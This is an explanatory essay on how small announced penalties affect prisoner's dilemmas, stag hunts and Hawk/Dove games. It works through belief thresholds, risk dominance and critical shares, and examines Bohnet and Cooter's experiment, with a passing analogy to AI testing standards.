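# Announced Penalties in Coordination Games and Prisoner's Dilemmas, and What They Imply for AI Safety Standards

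## The two games and the three ways a penalty can act

An announced penalty is a loss that an authority attaches to one choice, with a size and probability that everyone learns before choosing. A speeding fine is a familiar example. Economists usually explain the effect of such penalties as deterrence. A driver compares what he gains by speeding with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it, and slows down if the expected penalty is larger. If one speeder in a thousand has to pay a $50 fine, the expected penalty is five cents, and by this account the fine should have almost no effect.

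Penalties too weak to deter people sometimes still change what they do. In *Expressive Law*, Bohnet and Cooter (2003) announced small, improbable penalties to people playing different games. The penalties had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma but changed behaviour sharply in a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In a coordination game, a player's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do, and there is more than one outcome they can settle on.

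A town that wants dog owners to clean up after their animals, or a government that wants companies to test their AI systems before selling them, may be able to impose only a weak penalty. Whether that penalty is worth announcing depends a good deal on whether the dog owners or companies are playing a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate rooms. She can prove a misdemeanour against both, but she needs a confession to prove the felony. In the version in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams 2008), if only one suspect confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves five years. If both confess, each serves three years, and if neither does, each serves one year for the misdemeanour. The table shows the years as negative numbers, with the first suspect's before the second's.

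| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **First confesses** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the police) and confessing counts as defecting. Confessing shortens the first suspect's sentence by one year if the second stays silent and by two years if the second confesses. Confessing is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. The second suspect reasons the same way, so both confess and serve three years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

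Game theorists call that result an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only equilibrium in the game. Mutual silence is not one, because either suspect could go free by talking.

Two farmers who pump from the same well in a dry summer may face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by pumping more whether or not the other holds back, but both would be better off if both held back.

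### The stag hunt and Hawk/Dove

If the prosecutor has no misdemeanour charge to fall back on, both suspects walk free when neither talks. McAdams also works through this case, with one year for a suspect who alone confesses, twelve for one who alone stays silent, and seven each if both confess. A suspect who expects the other to stay silent now prefers silence, and one who expects a confession prefers to confess. There are two equilibria, mutual silence and mutual confession, and both suspects prefer mutual silence.

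This is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The term "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau, who imagined hunters who could each catch a hare alone but had to work together to catch a stag.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both hunters do best if they hunt the stag together. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 3, so two sensible hunters who doubt each other can both end up hunting hare. Similarly, a bank depositor is content to leave money in the bank if the others do, but wants to withdraw it if enough of them are withdrawing theirs.

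Hawk/Dove, also known as Chicken, is a coordination game in which the players also have conflicting interests. Two drivers reach a crossroads where the traffic light has failed. Each would like to go first but would much rather wait than crash.

| | Second waits (Dove) | Second goes (Hawk) |
|---|---|---|
| **First waits (Dove)** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **First goes (Hawk)** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits, and the drivers disagree about which is better. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, see the same structure in neighbours who dispute a strip of land and in strangers who dispute a lit cigarette. They add that both sides must regard an open fight as the worst outcome. If one neighbour values the land enough, or expects to lose little enough by fighting, the game has a single equilibrium,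 so there is no coordination problem.

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Hawk/Dove are more alike than their stories suggest. In each game, both players get *a* if they both cooperate and *d* if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *b* and the cooperator gets *c*. A prisoner's dilemma has *b* > *a* > *d* > *c*. Swapping the first two payoffs in that ordering gives a stag hunt, *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*, where *b* can equal *d* because a hare is worth the same whether or not the other hunter is also after one. Swapping the last two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma instead gives Hawk/Dove, *b* > *a* > *c* > *d*. An observer who knows the payoffs only roughly can easily mistake one game for another.

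### What the players must know about each other

Two hunters who would both prefer the stag each need to expect the other to hunt it, and a private recommendation is not enough to create that expectation. Suppose each receives a letter recommending stag but does not know that the other received one. Each learns what the sender wants but nothing about what the other hunter will do, so hunting hare still looks safer.

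Common knowledge would settle the matter. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, takes this definition from the philosopher David Lewis and then relaxes it, since nobody reasons through an infinite series before acting. In his view it should be enough that people hold the first few of these beliefs and have reason to hold the rest, much as a person has reason to believe that 48 times 24 is 1,152 before doing the sum. A notice in the village square would create common knowledge in this relaxed sense.

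So how people hear of a penalty matters. A private letter threatening a fine can deter as well as a public notice, but it is a poor way to change what people expect of each other.

### Deterrence, framing and equilibrium selection

Deterrence works by lowering the expected payoff of one choice. If the penalty lowers it enough, a different choice becomes best. This can happen in any game, and also when there are no other players, as with a person alone on an empty road.

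Framing changes what people value. The penalty marks an act as wrong, and some people who hear of it avoid the act for that reason, independently of the punishment and of what others do. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, describes a person who has internalized a norm as bearing a psychological penalty for breaking it. His test is whether that person will give something up to comply, even after counting the advantages of complying. Framing is hard to observe outside a laboratory because legislators tend to forbid what people already dislike. Lane et al. (2023) address this problem by studying laws that set a numerical limit. Without the law, nobody would think a driver with 0.081 per cent alcohol in the blood much worse than one with 0.079. If people judge the two very differently where the limit is 0.08, the law is the likely cause.

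Equilibrium selection works through expectations. The payoffs and people's values barely change, but each player now thinks the others are more likely to avoid the penalised choice, and so avoids it too.

Only this last channel requires a game with more than one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma tabulated above, let *q* be the probability the first suspect assigns to the second staying silent. He expects to serve 5 − 4*q* years if he stays silent and 3 − 3*q* if he confesses, so confessing shortens his expected sentence by 2 − *q* years. That is two years if he is sure the other will confess and one year if he is sure the other will stay silent. Confessing is therefore better at every value of *q*, and an announcement that changes only *q* does not change his best choice. In the stag hunt, let *q* be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. Hunting stag then has an expected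 payoff of 4*q* and hunting hare a payoff of 3, so stag becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 3/4.

The point also holds for games without a dominant choice if they have a single stable equilibrium. Cooter considers a community in which wrongdoing becomes less profitable, relative to honesty, as more people do wrong. The community settles at a fixed mix of honest and dishonest members. If an announcement briefly persuades everyone that honesty is about to spread, they expect dishonesty to be more profitable, and the old mix returns. In such a community, an unenforced law brings modest benefits at best, and only if it changes what people value.

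All of this depends on the payoffs as the players see them. McAdams notes that altruism can change the game. If someone dislikes cheating a cooperative partner, a game whose monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma may be a stag hunt for them, so expectations matter. The three channels also don't cover everything. *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (Nadler, 2017) discusses a 2015 book in which McAdams separates sanctions, legitimacy, coordination and information. Legitimacy, the sense that an authority has a right to obedience, is close to framing, but information is different. Drivers can infer from a seat-belt law something about what legislators know about crashes and what their neighbours think of people who don't buckle up. Players in an experiment who can see the whole payoff table have no such risks to learn about, but people subject to a real safety rule may learn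 a good deal from the fact that someone wrote it.

### From Schelling to McAdams

The central idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had agreed only on the day. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to call heads or tails to match a partner, 86 per cent called heads. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning equilibria that players expect one another to choose because they stand out in some way.

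People reason their way to these answers, at least in part. In a later experiment that McAdams reports, 35.2 per cent of subjects who were free to name any flower said "rose". Among those paid more for matching a partner, 66.7 per cent did. Many in the second group must have thought of another flower first and then considered what a stranger would say.

Schelling also saw that an outsider can create a focal point. He expected drivers to obey a bystander who steps into the crossroads with the broken light and starts directing traffic. The bystander has no authority and cannot fine anyone, but a driver who is told to stop and sees the other car being waved on has good reason to expect that car to move.

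Cooter applied this to law in 1998 with a model of tipping. Suppose everyone in a community does wrong, and people are better off doing right only once more than 75 per cent of them do. Nobody gains by reforming alone, but if a new law induces 76 per cent to switch at once, the rest follow out of self-interest. In another of his cases 31 per cent is enough, but the community then settles with a quarter of its members still doing wrong, and only enforcement will reduce that share. If the law moves just 25 per cent, they drift back to doing wrong. Cooter suggested that smoking bans in American airports and laws on dog mess had worked by tipping, since most people obeyed as soon as they heard of them. That is plausible, but it rests on two anecdotes. He also warned that lawmakers seldom know where the tipping point lies and that failed attempts can breed cynicism.

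The model also doesn't explain what moves the first 76 per cent. Cooter's answer was that citizens respect the law. On that account, framing seems to move the first 76 per cent, and equilibrium selection those who follow.

McAdams's focal point theory, published in 2000, does not depend on people respecting the law. He argues that solving a cooperation problem requires changing the payoffs, while solving a coordination problem requires only the right expectations, which a legal rule can create by being public and distinctive. Publicity alone may not be enough, because if many people already recommend each of three rival systems of measurement, one more recommendation will have little effect. On McAdams's account, the formal threat of a sanction can still set a law apart from other advice, even if everyone expects to lose nothing from it. The threat also gives people a reason to find out what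 the law is. A penalty far too weak to deter people could therefore still help them coordinate. He conceded that the experiments he could cite had not tested law directly and that their support was speculative.

Some scholars doubt that the effect is large. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose 2015 book Nadler discusses alongside McAdams's, holds that people rarely obey a law they disagree with unless something forces them to. Rasmusen, an economist who reviewed both books, thought that coercion seems to dominate law, but that a considerable part of law serves coordination, information and other uses.

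By 2008 McAdams was complaining that legal scholars paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma and too little to other games. A search of American law journals found 3,051 documents that mentioned the dilemma, 121 that mentioned the stag hunt and 101 that mentioned Hawk/Dove. He thought the dilemma was tempting because its single equilibrium gives a clear prediction and because sanctions that solve it leave everyone better off. He also argued that coordination games are at least as common in life, partly because the 78 possible games with two players and two choices include eleven variants of coordination games and four of the dilemma. This part of his argument is weak, because the count would settle the matter only if payoffs in life were distributed at random, and McAdams admits nobody knows whether they are.

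His examples of outright error are more persuasive. Ten articles discussed bank runs together with the prisoner's dilemma, and none with the stag hunt. Bank runs fit the stag hunt better, because withdrawing money has costs and a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in has no reason to bear them. Some writers even get the original story wrong. In a 1989 judicial opinion, Judge Frank Easterbrook described two prisoners who would both go free if both kept quiet, while a lone confessor would serve a year. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is a stag hunt, because each prisoner does best to keep quiet if the other does.

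## Working out what a penalty does to a game

Three numbers determine whether a penalty leaves players in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or some other game. The first, *g*, is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates. The second, *l*, is the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other defects. The third, *F*, is the expected penalty for defecting. In the previous section's notation, *g* = *b* − *a* and *l* = *d* − *c*. For the two suspects, *g* was one year of prison avoided and *l* was two. The payoffs in the worked examples are made up, except where the text names an experiment.

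### Two players

The penalty lowers a defector's payoff by *F* on average, whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator therefore yields *g* − *F* more than cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields *l* − *F* more. Cooperating is better when the difference is negative.

| Expected penalty | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects | Resulting game |
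|---|---|---|---|
| *F* below both *g* and *l* | Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *F* above *g* but below *l* | Cooperate | Defect | Stag hunt |
| *F* above *l* but below *g* | Defect | Cooperate | Hawk/Dove |
| *F* above both | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperation is dominant |

*Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) sorts two-player games by the same two differences. A penalty just subtracts *F* from each of them.

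In one prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Here *g* = 1 and *l* = 2, as in the suspects' game.

| | No penalty | *F* = 0.5 | *F* = 1.5 | *F* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect against a cooperator** | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both defect** | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
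| **Cooperate against a defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Game** | Dilemma | Dilemma | Stag hunt | Cooperation dominant |

An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers defectors' payoffs but does not change either player's best choice. At 1.5, a player who expects cooperation prefers to cooperate, because cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2.5, but a player who expects defection still prefers to defect. At 2.5, cooperating is better in both cases, so neither player needs to predict what the other will do.

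In the stag hunt at *F* = 1.5, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and it now gives each player 0.5 instead of 2 (unless the authority hands the fines back). An authority that can impose only a penalty this large also has to get people to expect cooperation, or it may leave them worse off than before. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), which models punishment as a change in effective payoffs, describes the stag hunt as a "stepping stone" between the dilemma and a game in which cooperation is best for everyone.

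The game becomes Hawk/Dove instead if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises to 5 and the payoff for defecting together falls to 1, so that *g* = 2 and *l* = 1. With *F* = 1.5, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 rather than 3) and by cooperating with a defector (0 rather than −0.5). In equilibrium, one player cooperates while the other defects and pays the penalty. Persuading each player that the other will cooperate would be a mistake here, because both would then want to defect.

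If *g* and *l* are equal, the two middle rows of the first table disappear. As the penalty rises, defection stays dominant until the penalty passes their common value, and then cooperation becomes dominant. So a flat penalty can turn a dilemma into a coordination game only if the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does.

That conclusion assumes the penalty is the same whatever the other player does, and sometimes it isn't. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, mentions drivers who double-park and care about safety in numbers. If a warden can ticket only a few cars, the expected penalty is lower for a driver who double-parks among many others. The remedy is to compare *g* with the penalty for defecting alone and *l* with the penalty for defecting together. When *g* and *l* are both 1, an expected penalty of 1.5 for a lone defector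 and 0.75 for each of two defectors creates a stag hunt, which no flat penalty could do.

Experimenters have tested penalties of this kind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, describe an experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman in which players could vote for a fine on any player who defected alone. The fine made mutual cooperation an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. In a later experiment by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, the fine reduced the payoff to both choices but took more from defectors, so cooperation became dominant. For such a fine, *F* is the amount taken from defectors minus the amount taken from cooperators. In both experiments, groups that voted for the fine earned more, though only about half of the voters or groups chose it at first.

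### The belief threshold

Let *q* again be the probability that the other player cooperates. Defecting then pays more than cooperating by

*q*(*g* − *F*) + (1 − *q*)(*l* − *F*) = *l* − *F* − *q*(*l* − *g*).

In a stag hunt *l* is larger than *g*, so this advantage shrinks as *q* rises. It reaches zero at

*q* = (*l* − *F*) / (*l* − *g*).

This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation at which cooperating is a best choice. In the dilemma above with *F* = 1.5, it is (2 − 1.5) / (2 − 1), or 0.5.

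A penalty works the same way in a game that is already a stag hunt. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3 rather than 2, because nobody else is hunting hares. Hunting hare when the other hunts stag lowers a hunter's payoff by 1, so *g* = −1, while *l* = 2. The threshold is 2/3. An expected penalty of 0.5 for hunting hare lowers it to 1.5/3, or 1/2. Both equilibria remain, so the penalty deters nobody by the usual test, but a hunter who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hunt stag should now switch from hare to stag.

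To test whether an announcement affects beliefs, an experimenter would therefore want a penalty that leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose the penalty is a 10 per cent chance of losing 2.00, the same probability that Bohnet and Cooter used. The expected penalty is 0.20, which on its own would lower the threshold to 0.6. If the experimenter also pays 0.20 more for hunting hare, the two cancel and the threshold stays at 2/3. Hunters who care only about their average earnings then have no new reason to hunt stag unless their expectations of each other change.

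### Risk aversion

Most people don't value a gamble at its average payoff, and the offset penalty is a gamble. A common way to model this is to let utility be the square root of money, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

With square-root utility, hunting stag together is worth 2, hunting hare while the other hunts stag is worth about 1.732, and both hunting hare is worth about 1.414. The threshold is 1.414 / (2 − 1.732 + 1.414), or about 0.841, even before anyone announces a penalty. Hunting stag is the riskier choice, so risk-averse hunters need more assurance that the other will hunt stag too.

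With the offset penalty, a hunter who goes for hare while the other hunts stag gets 3.20 nine times in ten and 1.20 otherwise, for an average utility of about 1.720. If both hunt hare, each gets 2.20 or 0.20 with the same odds, for an average utility of about 1.380. The threshold becomes 1.380 / (2 − 1.720 + 1.380), or about 0.831. If the payoffs are in dollars, the gamble is as bad for a hunter as a certain loss of about 4 cents when the other hunts stag and 10 cents when both hunt hare. The offset penalty therefore still deters hunting hare, but only enough to move the threshold by one percentage point.

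With the same offset penalty, defecting remains dominant by a wide margin in the dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Against a cooperator, defecting gives an average utility of about 1.993, while cooperating gives 1.732. Against a defector, defecting gives 1.380 and cooperating gives 0.

Some evidence also suggests that risk aversion matters less in practice than in the arithmetic. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had students play fifteen rounds, each made up of sixteen stag hunts with different payoffs. Some students earned money directly. Others earned percentage points of a chance to win $35, so anyone who preferred winning to not winning had reason to maximise average points. The two groups behaved differently in three of the sixteen games in the first round and in none by the last. However, the stakes were small,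 and a company that might go bankrupt over a fine could be much more cautious than a student who might miss out on $35.

### Risk dominance

One half is a natural benchmark for the belief threshold. In a two-player stag hunt like these, hunting stag is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action, which means its threshold is below 1/2. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a way to predict which of several equilibria people will reach.

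*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives an equivalent test, which multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the hunters' game without a penalty, each hunter would lose 1 by leaving mutual stag and 2 by leaving mutual hare. The products are 1 and 4, so hare is risk dominant. An expected penalty of 0.5 makes all the losses 1.5, and anything larger makes stag risk dominant. In general, cooperation becomes risk dominant once *F* exceeds the midpoint of *g* and *l*.

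It is less clear whether people follow this rule. In the last round of the experiment with sixteen games, Dal Bó and colleagues found that 10 per cent of students hunted stag in a game with a threshold of 2/3, and 97 per cent did in the game with the lowest threshold, about 0.24. Lowering the threshold had little effect while it stayed above 1/2 and a large effect once it fell below 1/2. Given these results, a penalty that lowered a threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 might have almost no effect.

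But risk dominance did not fully predict what people chose. In one game whose threshold was about 0.43, more than 90 per cent hunted stag in one session and fewer than 20 per cent did in another. The researchers also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, and found groups in which everyone hunted stag even though hare was risk dominant. Students who played one game at a time hunted stag more often than those who faced all sixteen together. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) separated the effects of an equilibrium's riskiness and its payoff, and found that people respond to both. An analyst can use the threshold to work out how much assurance a player needs, but it does not reliably predict how much a particular group has.

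### Many players and the critical share

With more than two players, a player's best choice depends on how many of the others cooperate. The critical share is the smallest share of the others whose cooperation makes cooperating the player's best choice.

Barrett and Dannenberg gave groups of five a choice between two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 5, and every contribution cost the contributor 5 and paid 2 to each member of the group, including the contributor. If everyone contributed, each player ended the round with 10. But contributing always left a player 3 worse off than defecting, however many others contributed, so an expected penalty below 3 would still have left defecting more profitable.

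In the other game, a "tipping" game, only contributors received the benefits. A player did better by contributing if at least two of the other four did. A costlier version added 2 to the cost of contributing, which raised the threshold to three others. In that version, an expected penalty of 0.5 for not contributing would leave the threshold at three, because with only two others contributing, a player would earn 4 by contributing and 4.5 by refusing. A penalty of 1.2 would reduce the payoff from refusing to 3.8 and lower the threshold to two. In small groups, a penalty can leave the critical share unchanged when a slightly larger one would lower it substantially.

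Every group that played a tipping game ended up with full contributions. In the sessions that offered the costlier version, contributions in the dilemma fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Yet ten of the twenty groups in those sessions never chose the tipping game, apparently because the dilemma paid more if everyone cooperated. The groups chose their game by public vote, so players could infer something about what the others would do, and this may explain much of the perfect coordination.

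A critical share is easy to confuse with Schelling's number, which is how many people must cooperate for the cooperators to be better off than if nobody had. In Barrett and Dannenberg's dilemma that number is three, since three contributors earn 6 each instead of 5. But any one of them could earn 9 by withdrawing, so cooperation needs enforcement even when it leaves the contributors better off. In the tipping game, three contributors also earn 6 each, but one who withdraws earns only 5. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther 2004) studies the smallest coalition that can tip a group from a poor equilibrium to a good one, which has to be large enough to change what outsiders want to do.

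Punishment by other players can also lower the critical share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread. In *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma Game* (2023), harsher retaliation reduces this share but never to zero, so a population made up entirely of defectors stays that way. An outside authority with a large enough penalty doesn't have this problem.

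Predicting which equilibrium a group will reach is harder with more than two players. Suppose each of five hunters gets 1 from hunting stag if all five do so and 0 otherwise, while a hare is worth *x*. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories, all of which select stag for two hunters if *x* is below 0.5. Applied to this example, their formulas give four different limits. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects stag if *x* is below about 0.28. Another theory assumes each hunter expects every other to hunt stag with probability 0.5, independently, which puts the limit at 0.0625, the probability that all four others hunt stag. In a third, the limit does not depend on the number of hunters and stays at 0.5.

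Van Damme and Carlsson's own theory selects stag only when a hare is worth less than one divided by the number of hunters, which is 0.2 for five hunters. If a hare is worth 0.5, an authority would need to lower its expected value by 0.3 for the theory to select stag with five hunters, and by 0.4 with ten. Under most of these theories, cooperation becomes more fragile when it requires everyone, but their results differ so much that an analyst shouldn't rely heavily on any one of them.

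### Moving beliefs without moving payoffs

Van Damme and Carlsson get their answer by removing a little common knowledge. Each hunter estimates the number of hares in the forest, with a small private error. A hunter who sees hares everywhere ignores the stag. A hunter who sees slightly fewer hares deserts too, suspecting that someone else has seen enough to desert. A hunter who sees fewer still has the same worry, and so on down to the limit, however small the errors are. The result depends on the hunters estimating the same number. If each hunter instead has an independent and sufficiently small chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare, they can go on hunting stag together.

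A public announcement can have the opposite effect, because it gives each hunter a reason for confidence and each can see that the others have it too. In the two-player stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, suppose each hunter thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hunt stag. Stag then pays 2.4 on average and hare 2.6, so both hunt hare. If an authority announces the offset penalty and each hunter's estimate rises to 70 per cent, stag pays 2.8 and hare 2.7, so both hunt stag, as each expected the other to do.

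The estimates may rise, but the payoffs don't force them to. A hunter may think that some people will overlook the offset, or will avoid hare because an authority has penalised it. A hunter who does neither himself can still switch to stag if he thinks that enough others will, or that they expect him to. Sometimes a suggestion alone is enough, as when the bystander directs traffic at the crossroads with the broken light.

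As in Cooter's tipping model, the rise must also carry players past the threshold. A real penalty can help by lowering that threshold. An expected penalty of 0.15 with no offset brings it down to about 0.62, so hunters who start at 0.60 need a rise of only about 0.02.

An announcement may also change payoffs in ways that *F* leaves out. Schelling begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets, partly because they thought helmets put them at a disadvantage and partly because they feared ridicule. He observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, while nobody thinks that of a baseball player whose league requires one. A rule that removes the ridicule makes helmets more attractive even if the fine is trivial and expectations stay the same. An analyst who counted only the fine would wrongly attribute the whole effect to changed beliefs.

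## The experiment that announced one penalty in three games

Bohnet and Cooter designed their experiment to tell framing apart from equilibrium selection. They announced a penalty in three games and compared the results.

Economists usually study law as a deterrent, and sociologists often study it as a kind of education. Bohnet and Cooter suspected that both had overlooked law's largest effects. They argued that deterrence changes behaviour only at the margin, and that education has to change preferences that are fairly stable. But a law that changes expectations could move a whole community from one equilibrium to another.

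They circulated one version of the paper in March 2001 and another in November 2003. This account relies on the abstracts of both versions and on McAdams and Nadler's description of the coordination game. These sources give the penalty and the direction of each result, but not the full payoffs, group sizes, number of subjects, frequencies of each choice or statistical tests.

### A penalty that costs nothing on average

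Subjects chose between Left and Right. Some groups played without a penalty, and others heard that choosing Left would bring a penalty 10 per cent of the time.

In the coordination game, according to McAdams and Nadler, players in the groups with the penalty earned an extra 20 cents each time they chose Left, but lost 200 cents on average once in every ten such choices. These amounts cancelled out, so the average payoff to each choice was the same as in the groups without a penalty, whatever the other players did.

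As in the hunters' example, the offset is meant to remove deterrence for players who care only about their average earnings. If they start choosing Right more often, something other than the expected cost of Left must have changed.

The offset matters less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a small enough penalty leaves defecting dominant even without the offset. McAdams and Nadler describe the offset only for the coordination game. In their abstract, Bohnet and Cooter say only that the penalty in the dilemma did not change players' dominant choice.

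### Three games and two predictions

In the prisoner's dilemma, Left was the selfish choice. A player who switched to Right earned less whatever the others did, so Bohnet and Cooter reasoned that more people would choose Right only if more people acted morally. They therefore used the dilemma to test framing. If the announcement made Left seem wrong, some people should have stopped choosing it.

They repeated the test in a "crowding game". The name suggests that a choice becomes less rewarding as more people make it, as when drivers all take the same short cut. In this game too, each player had a dominant choice, so a change in expectations gave a selfish player no reason to switch.

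The third game resembled a stag hunt with many players. Everyone earned the most if everyone chose Right, but Right was risky. As McAdams and Nadler explain, a player who chose Right when most others chose Left earned less than one who chose Left when most others chose Right. Many of the groups without a penalty failed to reach the better equilibrium, so an announcement could potentially improve coordination.

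| Game | Prediction if the penalty makes Left seem wrong | Prediction if it changes only expectations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Fewer choose Left | No change | No change |
| **Crowding game** | Fewer choose Left | No change | No change |
| **Coordination game** | Fewer choose Left | A jump to Right is possible | A jump to Right |

The results in all three games matched the predictions for a penalty that works by changing expectations. Announcing the penalty had no effect in the dilemma or the crowding game, but Bohnet and Cooter report that behaviour in the coordination game jumped to the equilibrium everyone preferred. McAdams and Nadler describe the increase in choices of Right as significant.

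Bohnet and Cooter also reported in 2001 that the penalty had a larger effect when a smaller share of the players had to cooperate to tip the group. One would expect this from Cooter's tipping model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten people play repeatedly. Each has a 30 per cent chance of trying Right in the first round, and if enough do, everyone chooses Right in later rounds. Announcing the penalty raises that chance to 40 per cent. The chance that the group tips then rises from about 62 to 83 per cent if tipping takes three people, but only from about 1 to 5 per cent if it takes seven.

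This pattern is good evidence that the players were in a game with a tipping point. It is weaker evidence about why the announcement changed players' behavior, because the extra 10 percentage points would produce the same pattern whether they came from new expectations, moral discomfort or a dislike of gambling.

The experiment also couldn't show that law's largest effects come from coordination. Bohnet and Cooter deliberately removed deterrence, so we can't tell from their results how the jump compares with the effect of a heavy fine. The experiment gave education little chance to work, too. People may come to think an act is wrong after living for years under a law against it, and reading a few sentences of instructions is a poor substitute for that.

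### Small pushes away from Left

Bohnet and Cooter argue for expectations by ruling out the alternatives. The offset is supposed to rule out deterrence, and the prisoner's dilemma is supposed to rule out framing, which leaves expectations to explain the jump. Asking subjects what they thought the others would do would have been a more direct test, but neither abstract mentions it.

The prisoner's dilemma result can rule out only fairly strong influences. If defecting pays a dollar more, an influence worth ten cents to a player will not change that player's choice. In the coordination game, a player who is almost confident enough in the others to choose Right may switch for ten cents, and others may then follow. A weak influence could therefore have no visible effect in the dilemma and a large one in the coordination game, which is the contrast Bohnet and Cooter found.

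Risk aversion is one such influence. McAdams and Nadler point out that the penalty may still have deterred risk-averse subjects despite the offset. With the square-root utility used earlier, however, this effect moved the belief threshold by only about one percentage point.

Other attitudes to risk could matter more. Bohnet and Cooter cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory, which holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and to feel losses more strongly than gains. Someone who treats a 10 per cent chance as 15 per cent will count the penalty as a loss of 30 cents, 10 cents more than the compensation. In the hunters' game with a threshold of 2/3, a net loss of 10 cents would lower the threshold to about 0.63, if the payoffs are in dollars. In the dilemma used alongside it, defecting would still pay at least 90 cents more than cooperating. The lack of an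 effect in Bohnet and Cooter's dilemma is therefore no evidence that their subjects were indifferent to the gamble.

This objection probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Shifting the threshold by three or four percentage points changes the choices only of people whose expectations already lie in that range, unless their switching persuades others to switch too. But nobody can rule out that it explains the whole jump without knowing how close the groups were to tipping. An experimenter could check by telling other groups, in neutral words, that Left pays 20 cents more and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 cents. If those groups also moved to Right, the gamble itself would be the likely cause.

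### Pointing, condemning and pleasing

Neutral wording would also help with another problem. The instructions told subjects that choosing Left "will be punished", and McAdams and Nadler object that this both draws attention to Right, as a spinning arrow might, and condemns Left. Either effect could change what players expect. A subject might choose Right because everyone's attention is on it, or because people tend to avoid what an authority has called punishable.

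On both accounts the announcement works through expectations, so the objection doesn't change the main conclusion. It matters more for applying the result, because a regulator could simply recommend a standard if drawing attention is enough, but if condemnation is needed, the word "punished" may have an effect that a recommendation could not.

Condemnation could also directly affect subjects' values, and the dilemma is again a weak control for this effect. A subject may feel slightly uncomfortable about doing something punishable, but not enough to give up a dollar. In the coordination game, the same discomfort might make Right the better choice.

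Wording may matter outside the laboratory. In *Psychological Foundations of Incentives*, Fehr and Falk (2002) discuss an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which some Israeli kindergartens fined parents 10 shekels for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose to roughly twice the level at kindergartens without a fine, and it stayed there after the fine ended. Fehr and Falk suspect that the notice announcing the fine was partly to blame, because parents read in it that the fine would be added to their regular monthly bill, which made lateness look like something they could buy.

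Fehr and Falk's explanation also involves more than one equilibrium. Suppose parents are punctual partly to avoid disapproval, and the disapproval is strongest when most other parents are punctual. Then punctuality and lateness can each sustain themselves. The fine could have weakened the disapproval and moved parents towards lateness, and removing the fine would not have been enough to bring them back. If they are right, a small penalty can move a group to the worse equilibrium when people take it for a price. Bohnet and Cooter's subjects could hardly make that mistake after reading that Left would be punished. The strong wording makes the experiment harder to interpret, but it may be better for a law.

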